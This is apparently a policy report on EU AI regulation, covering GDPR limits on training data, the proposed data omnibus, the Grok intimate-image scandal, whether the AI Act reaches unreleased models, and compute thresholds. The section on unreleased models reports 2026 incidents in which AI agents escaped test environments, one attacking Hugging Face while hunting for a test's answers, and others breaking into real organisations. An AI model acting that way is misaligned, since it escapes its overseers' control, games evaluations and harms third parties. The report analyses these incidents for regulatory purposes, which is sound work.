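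Even a law that stays dormant until a trigger is met has drawbacks. To pass it, lawmakers would have to reopen Article 55, which could end up weaker. They would also have to choose the trigger now, with little evidence about which capabilities will matter. Outside verification is a safer first step because it is useful whether progress speeds up or stalls, and it would help the Commission tell which is happening. The 2027 review of the Code could strengthen verification for signatories without a new law.

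## The case for putting privacy and other rights first

Data protection authorities, privacy groups and rights organisations start with the harm that general-purpose models already cause, while advocates of stricter rules worry mostly about what future models could do. Developers trained these models on what people had written online without asking them, and the models sometimes repeat private facts about real people or invent false ones. In the winter of 2025–26, people used xAI's chatbot Grok to make sexual images of women and children on a huge scale. The privacy authorities and rights groups rely more on the GDPR, the EU's main privacy law, than on the AI Act, and many of them see the Commission's simplification drive as the biggest threat to the GDPR.

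### Training a model uses personal data

The text that developers collect from the web is full of names, opinions and family news. The GDPR covers any information about an identifiable person, even if that person made it public. Anyone who decides why and how to use such information is a "controller" under the GDPR and needs one of six legal grounds. One is consent, but a developer cannot ask everyone whose words appear in a web crawl. Developers therefore usually rely on "legitimate interest", which allows a controller to use data without consent if people's rights do not outweigh its reasons for using it.

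Sensitive data is a harder problem because the GDPR prohibits using information on health, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation unless one of several special exceptions applies, and legitimate interest is not one of them. A large web crawl will contain such information even if the developer does not want it.

People can also ask a controller to correct or erase their data. A controller can erase data from a database by deleting the record, but a language model has no such record, because each piece of training text slightly changes a vast number of parameters that also reflect everything else the model has learned. The developer can remove the text and train the model again, which is expensive, or block certain answers, which leaves the parameters unchanged. Researchers are working on "unlearning" methods, but it is hard to prove that the information is gone from a model.

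Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, asked ChatGPT about himself and got the false answer that he had murdered two of his sons. He complained to Norway's data protection authority in March 2025 with the help of the privacy group NOYB. By then ChatGPT searched the web for answers about people and no longer repeated the story, but NOYB argued that the false information could still be in the model.

### The test for legitimate interest

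In September 2024 Ireland's data protection authority, which supervises many of the large American technology companies in the EU, asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) how the GDPR applies to AI models. The EDPB, which brings together the national data protection authorities, responded that December with its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024).

The Board said a developer that relies on legitimate interest must pass three steps:

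1. The interest must be lawful, precisely stated and real. Developing a chatbot to assist users can qualify.
2. The processing must be necessary. If the developer could achieve the same purpose with a model that uses no personal data, it fails this step. Authorities should also check whether the amount of data is proportionate.
3. The rights and interests of the people concerned must not override the developer's interest. This depends partly on what they could reasonably expect, for example whether they had any relationship with the developer or even knew that their data was online.

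A minister who gives a newspaper interview can expect strangers to reuse it, but someone who described an illness in a small forum fifteen years ago probably expected only the other members to read it. A developer can improve its position in the third step with safeguards that go beyond its existing legal duties, such as leaving out certain websites or letting people opt out before training begins.

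The Board also found that personal data from training can remain "absorbed" in a finished model's parameters, even if the developer never meant the model to reveal it. A model counts as anonymous only if the chance of getting personal data out of it, by direct extraction or through ordinary questions, is insignificant for every person in the training data. Authorities must judge this case by case, and they may demand tougher tests for a public model than for one that only employees can use.

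If a model isn't anonymous, the GDPR also applies to companies that use it. A company that deploys someone else's model should check whether the developer trained it lawfully. If the developer trained a model unlawfully but then made it truly anonymous, the violation does not affect the model's later use. This gives developers a reason to remove personal data, but it also allows companies to lawfully use a model that was trained unlawfully. In other cases, an authority can order the developer to delete the training data or, as a last resort, the model.

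This test is demanding on paper, but it is not a ban. In May 2025, a higher regional court in Cologne refused to stop Meta from training on public Facebook and Instagram posts.

### What the data omnibus would change

The Commission proposed the data omnibus and the amendment to the AI Act on the same day in November 2025. The data omnibus would make it easier for developers to use personal data but would not change the duties in Articles 53 and 55 of the AI Act.

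| Subject | GDPR today | Commission proposal, November 2025 | Council position, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data for AI | Legitimate interest is possible after the three-step test | A new article names AI development and operation as possible legitimate interests | Keeps the article and adds the interests of third parties |
| Sensitive data in training sets | Prohibited unless a general exception applies | A new exception for AI | Keeps the exception with more safeguards |
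| Definition of personal data | Information about an identifiable person | Depends on whether the organisation holding the data can identify the person | Keeps today's definition and adds an article on coded data |
| Requests for one's own data | Controllers can refuse excessive requests | Wider grounds to refuse abusive requests | Controllers can refuse if they show an abusive intention |

The clause in the first row has caused the most anger. NOYB says the Council's text would make any use of personal data "in the context of AI" automatically lawful, including messages people wrote decades ago, and calls this "digital expropriation". That overstates the clause. *Artificial intelligence data ‘land grab’ looms amid proposed digital changes* (The Irish Times, 2026) quotes wording that lets companies process data for AI on the basis of legitimate interest "in accordance with" the existing GDPR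 provision, so the three-step test would still apply.

European Law Blog's *A Tempting Shortcut* (2026) makes a narrower and more convincing criticism. It argues that lawmakers would settle part of the first step in advance for everyone who develops or operates AI, although the courts have always required controllers to justify their own particular interest. An authority that starts by assuming AI is a legitimate purpose may then examine necessity and balance less critically. The clause also covers operating a system, so it applies to what users type into a chatbot, including what they write about other people. Under the current opinion, authorities should assess the risks to these people separately from the risks to people in the training data.

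Max Schrems, who founded NOYB, objects that the new article would favour a technology, whereas the GDPR allows processing for particular purposes, such as preventing fraud. He fears that companies could justify personalised advertising without consent by using AI for it, according to The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* (2026). A court might well reject that argument, but only if somebody brought a case.

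The Council's version also gives people a weaker right to object to the use of their data for AI than the Commission's. The Commission wanted that right to be unconditional. According to NOYB, the Council only refers to the existing right, under which a person must give reasons related to their own situation and the company can refuse if it has compelling grounds.

Critics won a partial victory on the definition of personal data. The Commission wanted data not to count as personal for a company that had no reasonable means of identifying anyone from it, even if the same data was personal for another company. In February 2026, the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, urged lawmakers to reject this change. The Council kept the old definition but added an article on pseudonymised data, in which a code replaces a person's name. *Digital Rulebook*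 (2026), a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, says the article follows a ruling of the EU's Court of Justice and leads to a similar result for an independent recipient that cannot identify the people behind the codes. NOYB still calls this a narrower definition because user IDs and IP addresses could often fall outside the GDPR.

In model training, this matters more for chat logs and customer records than for web text. A developer that buys a set of conversations labelled only with codes might be able to treat it as anonymous. But a crawl of news sites and forums contains people's names, so the GDPR would still apply.

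The changes to access requests could make all these rights harder to use. In *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec of the European Trade Union Institute apply the proposals to four past disputes over workers' data. In one, Uber drivers used the GDPR to find out how the company's systems set their pay and ratings, and a Dutch appeal court largely sided with them in 2023. Under the proposed rules, an employer could refuse such a request by arguing that the worker only wanted evidence for a lawsuit. Ponce Del Castillo (2026) argues more generally in *How the Digital Omnibus Could Unravel Europe's Digital Safeguards* that when a company no longer has to document something, the person it harmed may be unable to prove it. The Council's example of an abusive request, a stream of near-identical requests meant only to cause damage, is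 much narrower than the researchers feared, so how much protection workers lose will depend on which wording is adopted.

### Who supports the data omnibus and where it stands

The member states changed their minds twice. In April 2026 they opposed the AI clause, and Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* treated the matter as settled. In May, Cyprus, which then chaired the Council, moved the clause into a recital. The Council was due to agree its position in June, but Germany and seven other countries asked for more time, and more than 30 industry associations welcomed the delay, according to AAVIT's *Digital Omnibus* (2026). Ireland took over the chair in July and put the clause back into the binding text on 3 September. The Council agreed its position on 21 October.

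Germany supported the final text but had asked for it to go further. Its position paper called for largely abolishing people's rights to information and correction when AI systems are involved, according to NOYB, as reported in Kleine Zeitung's *Datenschützer warnt*.

Parliament is more divided. According to NOYB, most members of the centre-right European People's Party favour looser rules, the centre-left wants to keep the law as it is, and far-right members have increasingly turned against the changes. The People's Party holds only about a quarter of the seats and needs allies, so the AI clause could fail. MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026) reported that a joint draft report by two committees in June largely preserved the GDPR's safeguards on individual rights and automated decisions. Members have proposed more than 1,000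 amendments.

More than 100 civil-society organisations have called the package a covert attempt to dismantle Europe's digital protections. In Clubic's *On a l’impression que la Commission écoute davantage ceux qui enfreignent* (2026), Itxaso Domínguez de Olazábal of EDRi said the Commission had never shown that the problems came from the law rather than from poor enforcement. This criticism is hard to answer because the Commission did not carry out an impact assessment, although it does estimate that the package could save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029.

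As of late November, negotiations were waiting for Parliament to adopt its position, according to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026). NOYB thinks the law could pass early in 2027. That looks optimistic, because the 2026 amendment to the AI Act took four months from Parliament's position to entry into force even with a deadline approaching. A final text with the AI clause would probably reach the Court of Justice, which has struck down EU laws on data retention and data transfers to the United States.

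### Sensitive data for finding bias

Lawmakers have already widened access to sensitive data in one case, to protect another fundamental right, non-discrimination. To find out whether a recruitment tool rejects disabled applicants more often, its developer needs to know which applicants are disabled. The 2024 Act allowed providers of high-risk systems to use sensitive data for such checks, under strict conditions. The 2026 amendment extends this permission to companies that use high-risk systems and to providers and users of other AI systems and models, including developers of general-purpose models.

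The EDPB and the Supervisor supported letting companies use sensitive data to correct bias but had reservations about extending this beyond high-risk systems, according to Arnold & Porter's *EU Digital Omnibus*. Parliament insisted that companies use the data only where strictly necessary, and the Council had put the same condition in its position, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *Council of the EU agrees position to streamline rules on AI*. A company must show that other data, such as synthetic data, would not work. It must also keep the sensitive data secure and delete it once it has corrected the bias.

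These limits make the permission quite different from the proposed exception for training. A company may use the data to check for discrimination, but not to make a model more capable.

### Grok and the ban on intimate images

The rights camp's clearest success in extending the AI Act began with a scandal over Grok. In late December 2025, X made it easy for users to edit pictures with Grok. Users began replying to photos of women with requests to undress them or put them in bikinis, and Grok posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok made about three million sexualised images in eleven days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

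X first restricted the function to paying users on 9 January 2026. Less than a week later, after protests from governments in several countries, it announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing.

On 26 January the Commission opened a formal investigation into whether X complied with the Digital Services Act in deploying Grok. The Act requires the largest platforms to assess the risks of an important new function before they launch it in the EU, and then to reduce those risks. The Commission can fine a company up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, and the Act sets no deadline for such cases. In February the Irish data protection authority opened a separate inquiry under the GDPR.

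Both investigations concern one company, but many small "nudification" apps offered the same service. The AI Act did not yet ban such systems. The Code of Practice did not help much either, because sexual images are not among the four risks that every signatory must assess.

The Commission's proposed amendment to the AI Act was already before Parliament and the Council but did not cover such images. Spain suggested adding a ban. In comments published by the Council of the EU, Belgium supported the aim but did not want the ban to delay the rest of the package. Parliament and the Council both took up the idea, and the ban has applied since 2 December 2026, less than a year after the scandal began.

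According to the recitals of the European Union's amendment, a provider may not put a system on the market if it is intended to make child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the system lacks reasonable safeguards. These safeguards can include cleaning the training data, teaching the model to refuse, and filtering its output. Users break the law if they use a system to make such material. Fines for prohibited practices can reach €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

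The second part of the ban matters most for general-purpose AI, because xAI did not build Grok as an undressing app. A provider that could have prevented the misuse can no longer defend itself by saying that users misused a general tool. The Commission is also the natural enforcer, because Grok and X belong to the same group. The amendment gives the AI Office supervision of systems that a company builds on its own group's models, and extends the Commission's powers to AI systems embedded in very large platforms.

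The ban has two gaps. It excludes realistic images that leave intimate parts covered, so it would not apply to many of the bikini pictures of adults that Grok made. It also covers AI systems but not the models themselves, so a developer who publishes only a model's parameters may avoid it, leaving the responsibility with whoever turns the model into an app.

This episode weakens the argument that reopening the AI Act can only harm rights, but the conditions were unusual. The harm was visible, few people defended it, and a bill with an urgent deadline was already under negotiation. Someone whose old forum posts end up in a training set may never find out, so it is much harder to build the same pressure over the data omnibus.

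### What authors want and how developers reply

Authors, musicians and publishers also complain that the opt-out and the training-data summary required by the AI Act are too weak, because a novelist cannot learn from a broad summary whether a developer used a particular book. In March 2026, Parliament backed several of their demands in a non-binding resolution, including fair payment and a detailed list of the protected works a developer has used. It also wanted courts to presume that a developer had used a work if the developer did not meet its transparency duties. Court rulings may help rightsholders before any new legislation does. In November 2025, a Munich court found that OpenAI had infringed copyright because its models had memorised song lyrics, a finding similar to the EDPB's view that models can retain personal data.

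Developers reply that strict privacy rules deprive European models of data. Meta argues that a model needs Europeans' posts to understand their dialects, humour and local references. Without these posts, the argument goes, Europeans get worse products while companies elsewhere train on whatever they can find. The rules have also been hard to predict. When the Irish authority asked for the 2024 opinion, it noted that the national authorities had no common position. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (June 2026) criticised the Council for moving much of the reform into recitals and guidance while giving the EDPB a bigger role.

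The argument about language is reasonable, particularly for smaller languages with little text online. But the GDPR also burdens American and Chinese companies that offer their services in the EU. Looser rules could even put European developers further behind, since companies such as Google and Meta hold far more data about Europeans than Mistral does. Because the EDPB already accepts legitimate interest as a basis for training, the new clause would mainly give developers more certainty. Lawmakers could provide much of that certainty through common guidance on which safeguards are sufficient, and people would keep the protection of the full three-step test.

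## Whether the Act covers models that have not been released

The AI Act's duties on general-purpose models depend on a company placing a model on the EU market. In the summer of 2026, AI agents escaped from tests and broke into other organisations' computer systems. Some of the agents ran on models that their developer had not released, which led to a sharp legal dispute that year over whether the Act covers such models. The answer also matters for models that a company never intends to sell, including those it uses to build newer models.

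### The incidents

In July OpenAI disclosed that an agent running on unreleased models had left its test environment without human direction and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. The agent was looking for the answers to a test, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU*. OpenAI's technical report, published in late August, found that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role, according to *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026). Safety experts found that OpenAI's team had noticed unusual communications during tests in May but let training continue, according to Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026).

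On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its Claude models had broken into real organisations during cybersecurity tests. A configuration error had left supposedly isolated test environments connected to the internet. The next day, Commission officials said they were in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to The Financial Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Another OpenAI incident, involving a German website, became public around the start of September. When Virkkunen met the Scientific Panel on 9 October, she also mentioned incidents at Google DeepMind, Meta and independent evaluators, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

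### What the text says

Article 2(8) exempts from the Act "any research, testing or development activity" on a model or system before the company places it on the market or puts it into service. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, so a company cannot use it to try out an unfinished product on the public. Whether the exemption still applies after an agent escapes is unclear. The Act defines real-world testing as temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, in order to gather data. An escaped agent may not fit that definition, because nobody is testing it even though it is operating in the real world.

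Much of the dispute depends on the difference between the two events that end the exemption:

- Placing on the market is "the first making available" of a model or system on the EU market. Making available means supplying it for distribution or use there "in the course of a commercial activity", even free of charge.
- Putting into service applies only to systems. It includes supplying a system "for own use in the Union", so a company that builds a recruitment tool and uses it only on its own applicants in Europe has put it into service.

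The Act's article on scope covers general-purpose models only when a company places them on the market. The Act's definition also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before that point.

Under Recital 97, if a provider builds its own model into its own system and puts the system into service, the model should count as placed on the market. But the duties for models should not apply if the provider uses its model only for internal processes that are not essential to anything it offers to others and do not affect people's rights.

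### The argument for covering internal use

*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) bases much of its case for coverage on this recital. Matteo Pistillo of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, argues that a developer rarely uses a bare model for its own work. It builds a system by giving the model tools, access to code and computing power. When staff in the EU start using that system, the developer has put it into service, and under the recital the model inside it counts as placed on the market. Without this reading, the Act would cover a company's internal use of weaker, specialised AI but not of its most capable models.

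The exception for internal processes may not help a frontier developer much, because a model that helps write the company's next product is hard to call inessential. Pistillo notes that the Commission's July 2025 guidelines also list a model "used for internal processes" among their examples of placing on the market. Read together with the recital, that phrase most naturally means processes that a product depends on or that affect people's rights.

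A court might not accept the argument. A recital can help interpret an article but cannot override it, and Article 2 mentions putting into service for systems but not for models. The definitions also refer to use "in the Union" or on its market, so a developer could keep a model at its American offices and argue that it never supplied it in the EU. The Act does cover foreign systems whose output is used in the EU, and that output could include research results sent to staff in a European office. But that rule also applies only to systems, so the Commission would again need the recital to apply it to the model.

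Article 2(6) separately exempts models and systems built and used for the "sole purpose of scientific research and development". Pistillo interprets this exemption by analogy with the EU's chemicals law, which distinguishes small experiments under controlled conditions from work on scaling up production. On this reading, a small model built to study how AI deceives people would be exempt, but a model that speeds up the training of the next commercial product would not. The GDPR's recitals help the developers' case, because they count technological development and privately funded research as scientific.

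Even on Pistillo's reading, the tests a company runs before it starts using a model internally remain exempt. This makes it hard to apply his argument to the incidents of 2026, which began in tests.

### The Hugging Face case under two readings

OpenAI would benefit from a broad reading of the research exemption, and the Commission needs a narrow one. The table shows how each reading applies to the attack on Hugging Face.

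| Question | Broad exemption | Narrow exemption |
|---|---|---|
| Had OpenAI placed the models on the EU market? | No, because it had not supplied them to anyone outside the company | Possibly, if its staff in the EU already used them in a working system |
| Was this exempt testing? | Yes, because the escape was an accident during a test | Only until the agent left the test environment |
| Does the rule on real-world testing matter? | No, because OpenAI did not intend to test there | Yes, because it suggests that lawmakers meant to exempt only contained tests |
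| Did the duties in Article 55 apply? | No | Yes, including risk assessment and incident reporting |

The broad reading follows the wording more closely. OpenAI was not supplying anything to Hugging Face, and a break-in is hard to describe as making a model available "in the course of a commercial activity". OpenAI would still have to obey other laws. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told AFP that the EU also has laws on cybersecurity and data protection, according to The New Indian Express.

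The narrow reading fits the purpose of the Act better, since an agent that escapes onto the internet can do the same damage whether or not its developer has released it. But if the Act starts to apply only when the agent escapes, the developer would have had no duty to assess the risk beforehand, when doing so could have prevented the attack. It would only have to report the incident and limit the damage.

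The result also depends on facts that outsiders do not know. If OpenAI's staff already relied on the internal research model for everyday work, it was no longer only being tested, and Pistillo's argument could apply. If the model came from the same main training run as one already on sale, the Commission could treat the two as one model, because its guidelines count a provider's later versions as part of the same model's lifecycle. Hugging Face is an American company, so the result also depends on the effect on the EU market. OpenAI could also argue that the Commission had no power to fine model providers in July, although the duties already applied.

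The research exemption covers only work done before a model reaches the market. If any of the three Claude models was already on sale in the EU, the exemption cannot apply to Anthropic's tests of that model.

### The Commission's changing explanation

The Commission has said that the Act could apply to unreleased models, but its reasons have varied. In early September it told MLex (2026) that internal use of a model, such as the testing at OpenAI and Anthropic, might count as placing it on the market, and that it would assess each incident case by case. In October an official said that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing. According to Punto Informatico, the official added that the Act would apply if a model left the test environment and affected the EU market, as the official said had happened with Hugging Face.

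Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, published on 4 December, gives a third explanation. People familiar with the matter said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, despite the exemption. They expected the Commission to open formal proceedings in December or January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had asked both companies for information and was assessing their replies.

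If internal use counts as placing a model on the market, developers have duties for powerful models they use themselves, even when nothing goes wrong. If the Act applies only after a model escapes, a company that contains its models well never has to show the Commission how it does so. The argument about risk assessment looks the strongest, because Article 55 expressly covers risks from developing a model and both companies already have models on the market. The Commission would still have to show a link between the escaped model and one the Act covers.

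Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, said that judging incidents case by case "is not enough for legal certainty". He wants the Commission to explain its reading as soon as possible. He told MLex that lawmakers would need to update the Act if the exemption covers models that escape from tests. In his view, the risk begins once the technology exists, even before a company offers it to the public.

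Risto Uuk thinks the present text already rules out such a gap. He said nobody can read the Act as creating a "regulatory black hole" once an experimental agent leaves a controlled environment and starts operating in the real world. This is a good argument about the Act's purpose, but a court would also have to find a duty that applied to OpenAI at the time.

In *'AI must remain under human direction'*, Constantin (2026) reports that lawyers dispute the Commission's view and say the exemption puts testing out of its reach. Benifei and his three colleagues in Parliament read the exemption the same way, although they want stronger protection. Their criticism could help the companies, whose lawyers might quote a lead negotiator on the limits of the law.

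### What the Code requires before release

The Code of Practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, supports the idea that work on risk starts before a model is released. Signatories must assess and mitigate systemic risks "along the entire model lifecycle", including during development, and the Code's test of acceptable risk covers further development and use as well as release. The Code also treats the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk, and it requires the Model Report to describe how the company uses the model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models.

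The Code applies only to models within the Act's scope, so it cannot determine whether an unreleased model is covered. That question matters less for a model that a company plans to release, because after the release the Commission can ask how the company handled the risks during development.

A model that stays inside the company is a bigger problem. Kwon and Casper point out that the Code requires a Model Report only when a company places a model on the market (*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, 2026). For an internal model, the AI Office would mainly see the company's general safety framework and any serious incident reports. It could learn of an accident without knowing what the model could do in the months before. Signatories also define their own risk tiers, so a company could decide that a model used only by its own staff needs weaker safeguards.

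### California and New York name internal use directly

Two American states address internal use more explicitly than the EU does. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, both require large frontier developers to explain how they assess catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. These include the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight, and something close to this happened at OpenAI. The table draws on Kwon and Casper and describes the laws as they stood in January 2026.

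| | EU Act and Code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Covered only by interpretation | Named in the law | Named in the law |
| Regular reports on it | None | Confidential summary every quarter | Confidential summary every quarter |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at risk |
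| How the regulator learns which companies are covered | Providers notify it of models above the compute threshold | No registration | Developers register every two years |

Neither state has fully closed the gap. Developers must review their risk assessments before they deploy a model or use it "extensively" inside the company, but the laws do not define "extensively." A company could start with a few researchers, add more teams and tools each week, and never reach a clear point at which the review is due. The laws still require public transparency reports only when a company releases a model externally.

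The quarterly reports also contain only summaries, not the underlying test results, and neither law provides a way to check them independently. In Kwon and Casper's example, a company assesses a system in January, then retrains it and connects it to new tools every day in February. By March the system may be far more capable, but the company can treat each change as too small to disclose. The EU's Code has a similar weakness, because the provider judges whether a change is important enough to warrant updating its report.

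Under all these laws, a regulator can demand documents about a model only if it knows or suspects that the model exists. Users, journalists and competitors notice a released model, but they may not learn of an internal one until something goes wrong. New York's register lists developers but not the models they use internally. California instead protects certain employees who report safety concerns, and the AI Office has an anonymous channel for people who work with model providers.

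The EU could adopt the quarterly reports required by the American laws without the vague trigger. Under those laws, the regulator at least receives some information about internal use at fixed intervals, whereas the AI Office may have to establish that the Act applies before it can require an answer.

### What could settle the question

The Commission could publish new guidelines within months that clarify when a test ends and internal use begins, whether use by a few employees in Europe is enough, and which internal processes count as essential to a product. Organisations have already asked for clearer guidance on both research exemptions, especially for pre-clinical research and product development, according to the European Office of Cyprus's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*. But guidance written for medical researchers may not cover escaped agents in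 much detail, and new guidelines would not bind the courts.

A ruling by the EU's Court of Justice would be binding, but it is probably years away. The Commission would first have to finish an investigation and impose a fine or another measure. The company would then have to challenge it before the General Court, and the losing side could appeal. If formal proceedings began in January 2027 and lasted two years, like the case against X under the Digital Services Act, a final judgment would probably come after 2030. The judges might also decide only the case in front of them, so a ruling that the Act applies to an agent that attacks other companies would not necessarily cover a model that helps to design its successor. If the companies changed their practices and the Commission closed the cases, there would be no ruling.

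Only an amendment could settle the whole question in advance. The simplest version would extend "putting into service" to general-purpose models and limit the research exemption for those with systemic risk. Development is already a trigger in Illinois's AI law, according to Huxiu. Kwon and Casper describe two other possible triggers. One is what a system does, such as whether the company relies on it for important work or gives it access to sensitive infrastructure. This targets the risk well but would be hard for a regulator to verify. The other is the total computing power a company uses to run a model internally, which is easier to check but could cover harmless uses and miss dangerous ones.

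Each version would also bring some real research under the law. Developers have to run dangerous tests to find out what a model can do, and requiring paperwork before every experiment could discourage the tests that regulators most want. Lawmakers could reduce this burden by applying the change only to systemic-risk models and by requiring secure test environments instead of approval for each test. The change would then have little effect on university laboratories and most start-ups. The amendment would also need to clearly require developers to tell the AI Office about their most capable internal models, because the Office cannot ask about a model it does not know exists.

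## Whether training compute still identifies the riskiest models

The AI Office usually learns about a very powerful model because its provider has to notify the Commission. Providers usually have to do this when the model's training compute, measured in arithmetic operations (FLOP), reaches a threshold. When lawmakers chose this measure in 2023, the most capable models were generally those trained with the most compute. Developers have since learned to get much more capability from the same amount of compute, so the threshold may miss some capable models and catch many ordinary ones.

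### The figures in force

Article 51 sets the threshold for presuming systemic risk at 10^25 FLOP of training compute. Under the recitals, providers must count all the compute they use to improve the model before deployment, including compute for generating synthetic data and fine-tuning.

The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 add a lower figure for deciding whether a model is general-purpose. A model generally qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The consultation draft had proposed 10^22, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). To support the final figure, the Commission cited eight small models with 600 million to 3.8 billion parameters. Each took between 7.5×10^22 and 6.5×10^23 FLOP to train, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. The figure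 is only indicative. A model above it doesn't qualify if it can do just one narrow task, such as transcribing speech, while an unusually versatile model qualifies even if its training took less compute.

The guidelines also contain the one-third rule for companies that modify someone else's model. A company that cannot find out how much compute the original took uses a third of the legal threshold instead of a third of the original's compute. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* puts this at about 3.3×10^24 FLOP for a systemic-risk model. A Commission spokesperson said companies that make only small changes should not carry the full burden, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*. But small changes can greatly affect safety, and fine-tuning that removes a model's refusals to help with weapons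 takes too little compute to reach either limit.

None of these figures appears to have changed in 2026. That year's amendment did not alter Article 51. In May 2026 the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* page still listed 10^23 as the threshold for general-purpose models and described the higher threshold as "currently under review". Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* dates the guidelines to 18 July 2026, probably in error, since the Commission published them on 18 July 2025.

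### How to estimate training compute

In an annex to the guidelines, the European Commission (2025) describes two methods for estimating training compute. The hardware-based method multiplies the number of chips by their average speed and the length of the training run. For example, 10,000 chips that each average 4×10^14 operations per second would reach 10^25 FLOP in about 29 days.

The architecture-based method estimates training compute by counting the operations that the model's design requires. Developers train language models on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes its prediction and about four more when the training software calculates how to adjust the parameters. Training compute is therefore roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens.

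Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open model released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05×10^11) × (1.5×10^13) ≈ 3.6×10^25 FLOP

Meta used more than three times the threshold amount of compute to train its model. A company modifying this model would become a provider only if it used more than about 1.2×10^25 FLOP for the modification. If Meta had not disclosed its training compute, the limit would be 3.3×10^24 FLOP, so companies face a stricter limit when they build on models whose developers keep these figures secret.

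The formula covers only the main training run, so a provider has to add later training separately. Outsiders can rarely check the total because most leading developers publish neither the number of parameters nor the number of tokens.

### Why lawmakers chose compute

A developer can calculate training compute before training starts, but can test a model's abilities only once the model exists. The two-week period for notifying the Commission can therefore begin as soon as a developer knows a model will cross the threshold, perhaps months before release.

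Large training runs are also hard to hide, because they occupy thousands of specialised chips for weeks and use a lot of electricity. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) estimates that training a model at the compute threshold costs tens of millions of euros. A regulator can compare the training compute a provider reports with the provider's chip purchases or cloud bills, which takes much less work than testing whether a model can help someone make a weapon.

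*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) defends compute as a first filter. It argues that crossing a threshold should lead to notification and closer scrutiny, and that evaluations should then determine what safeguards a model needs. It also recommends updating thresholds over time and adding other measures. The AI Act relies on compute more heavily. When a model crosses the threshold, its provider faces all the duties of Article 55 unless it can rebut the presumption with evidence of what the model can do, as Technology's Legal Edge explains in *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025).

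### The same ability takes less compute every year

Researchers measure algorithmic progress by how quickly the compute needed for a given level of performance falls. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that the compute needed to match a well-known image classifier fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019, halving every 16 months.

Progress in language models seems to be faster. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale of capability. They used three generations of Meta's Llama models to estimate how much capability rises with compute, because models within each generation share a training recipe and differ mainly in compute. They attributed the rest of the improvement at the frontier to better algorithms. In their model, capability equals k × log(compute)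 + b, where k is the effect of compute and b is the quality of the algorithms. They estimated that k was 0.168 and that b rose by 0.297 a year, which implies that the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

The table applies several rates to a model that needed 10^25 FLOP in August 2024, when the Act entered into force.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Needed in August 2026 | Falls below 10^23 FLOP |
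|---|---|---|
| None (low end of Ho and colleagues' range) | 10^25 | Never |
| 1.7-fold (Hernandez and Brown's rate) | 3.5×10^24 | Mid-2033 |
| Sixfold (Ho and colleagues' central estimate) | 2.8×10^23 | Early 2027 |
| 50-fold (high end of their range) | 4×10^21 | Late 2025 |

The range is very wide, mainly because k differs across the three Llama generations. The highest estimates come from Llama 3.1, and Ho and colleagues trust those least. They assume that algorithms improve equally fast for small and large models, but they did not have enough data to test this.

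If the central estimate holds, matching a 2024 model trained with 10^25 FLOP will cost a hundredth as much by early 2027, perhaps a few hundred thousand euros. Under the guidelines, the new model would not normally even count as a general-purpose model.

Whether this is a failure depends on what the threshold is for. If it is meant to find the leading models, it should rise, because developers at the frontier keep using more compute and a model that only matches the best of 2024 is now far behind. It should fall if the aim is to find models that could help someone make a weapon, because training a model with that ability takes less and less compute. The Act's text fits the first purpose better, because it defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models and requires the Commission to keep the thresholds in line with "the state of the art".

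### Distillation, reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

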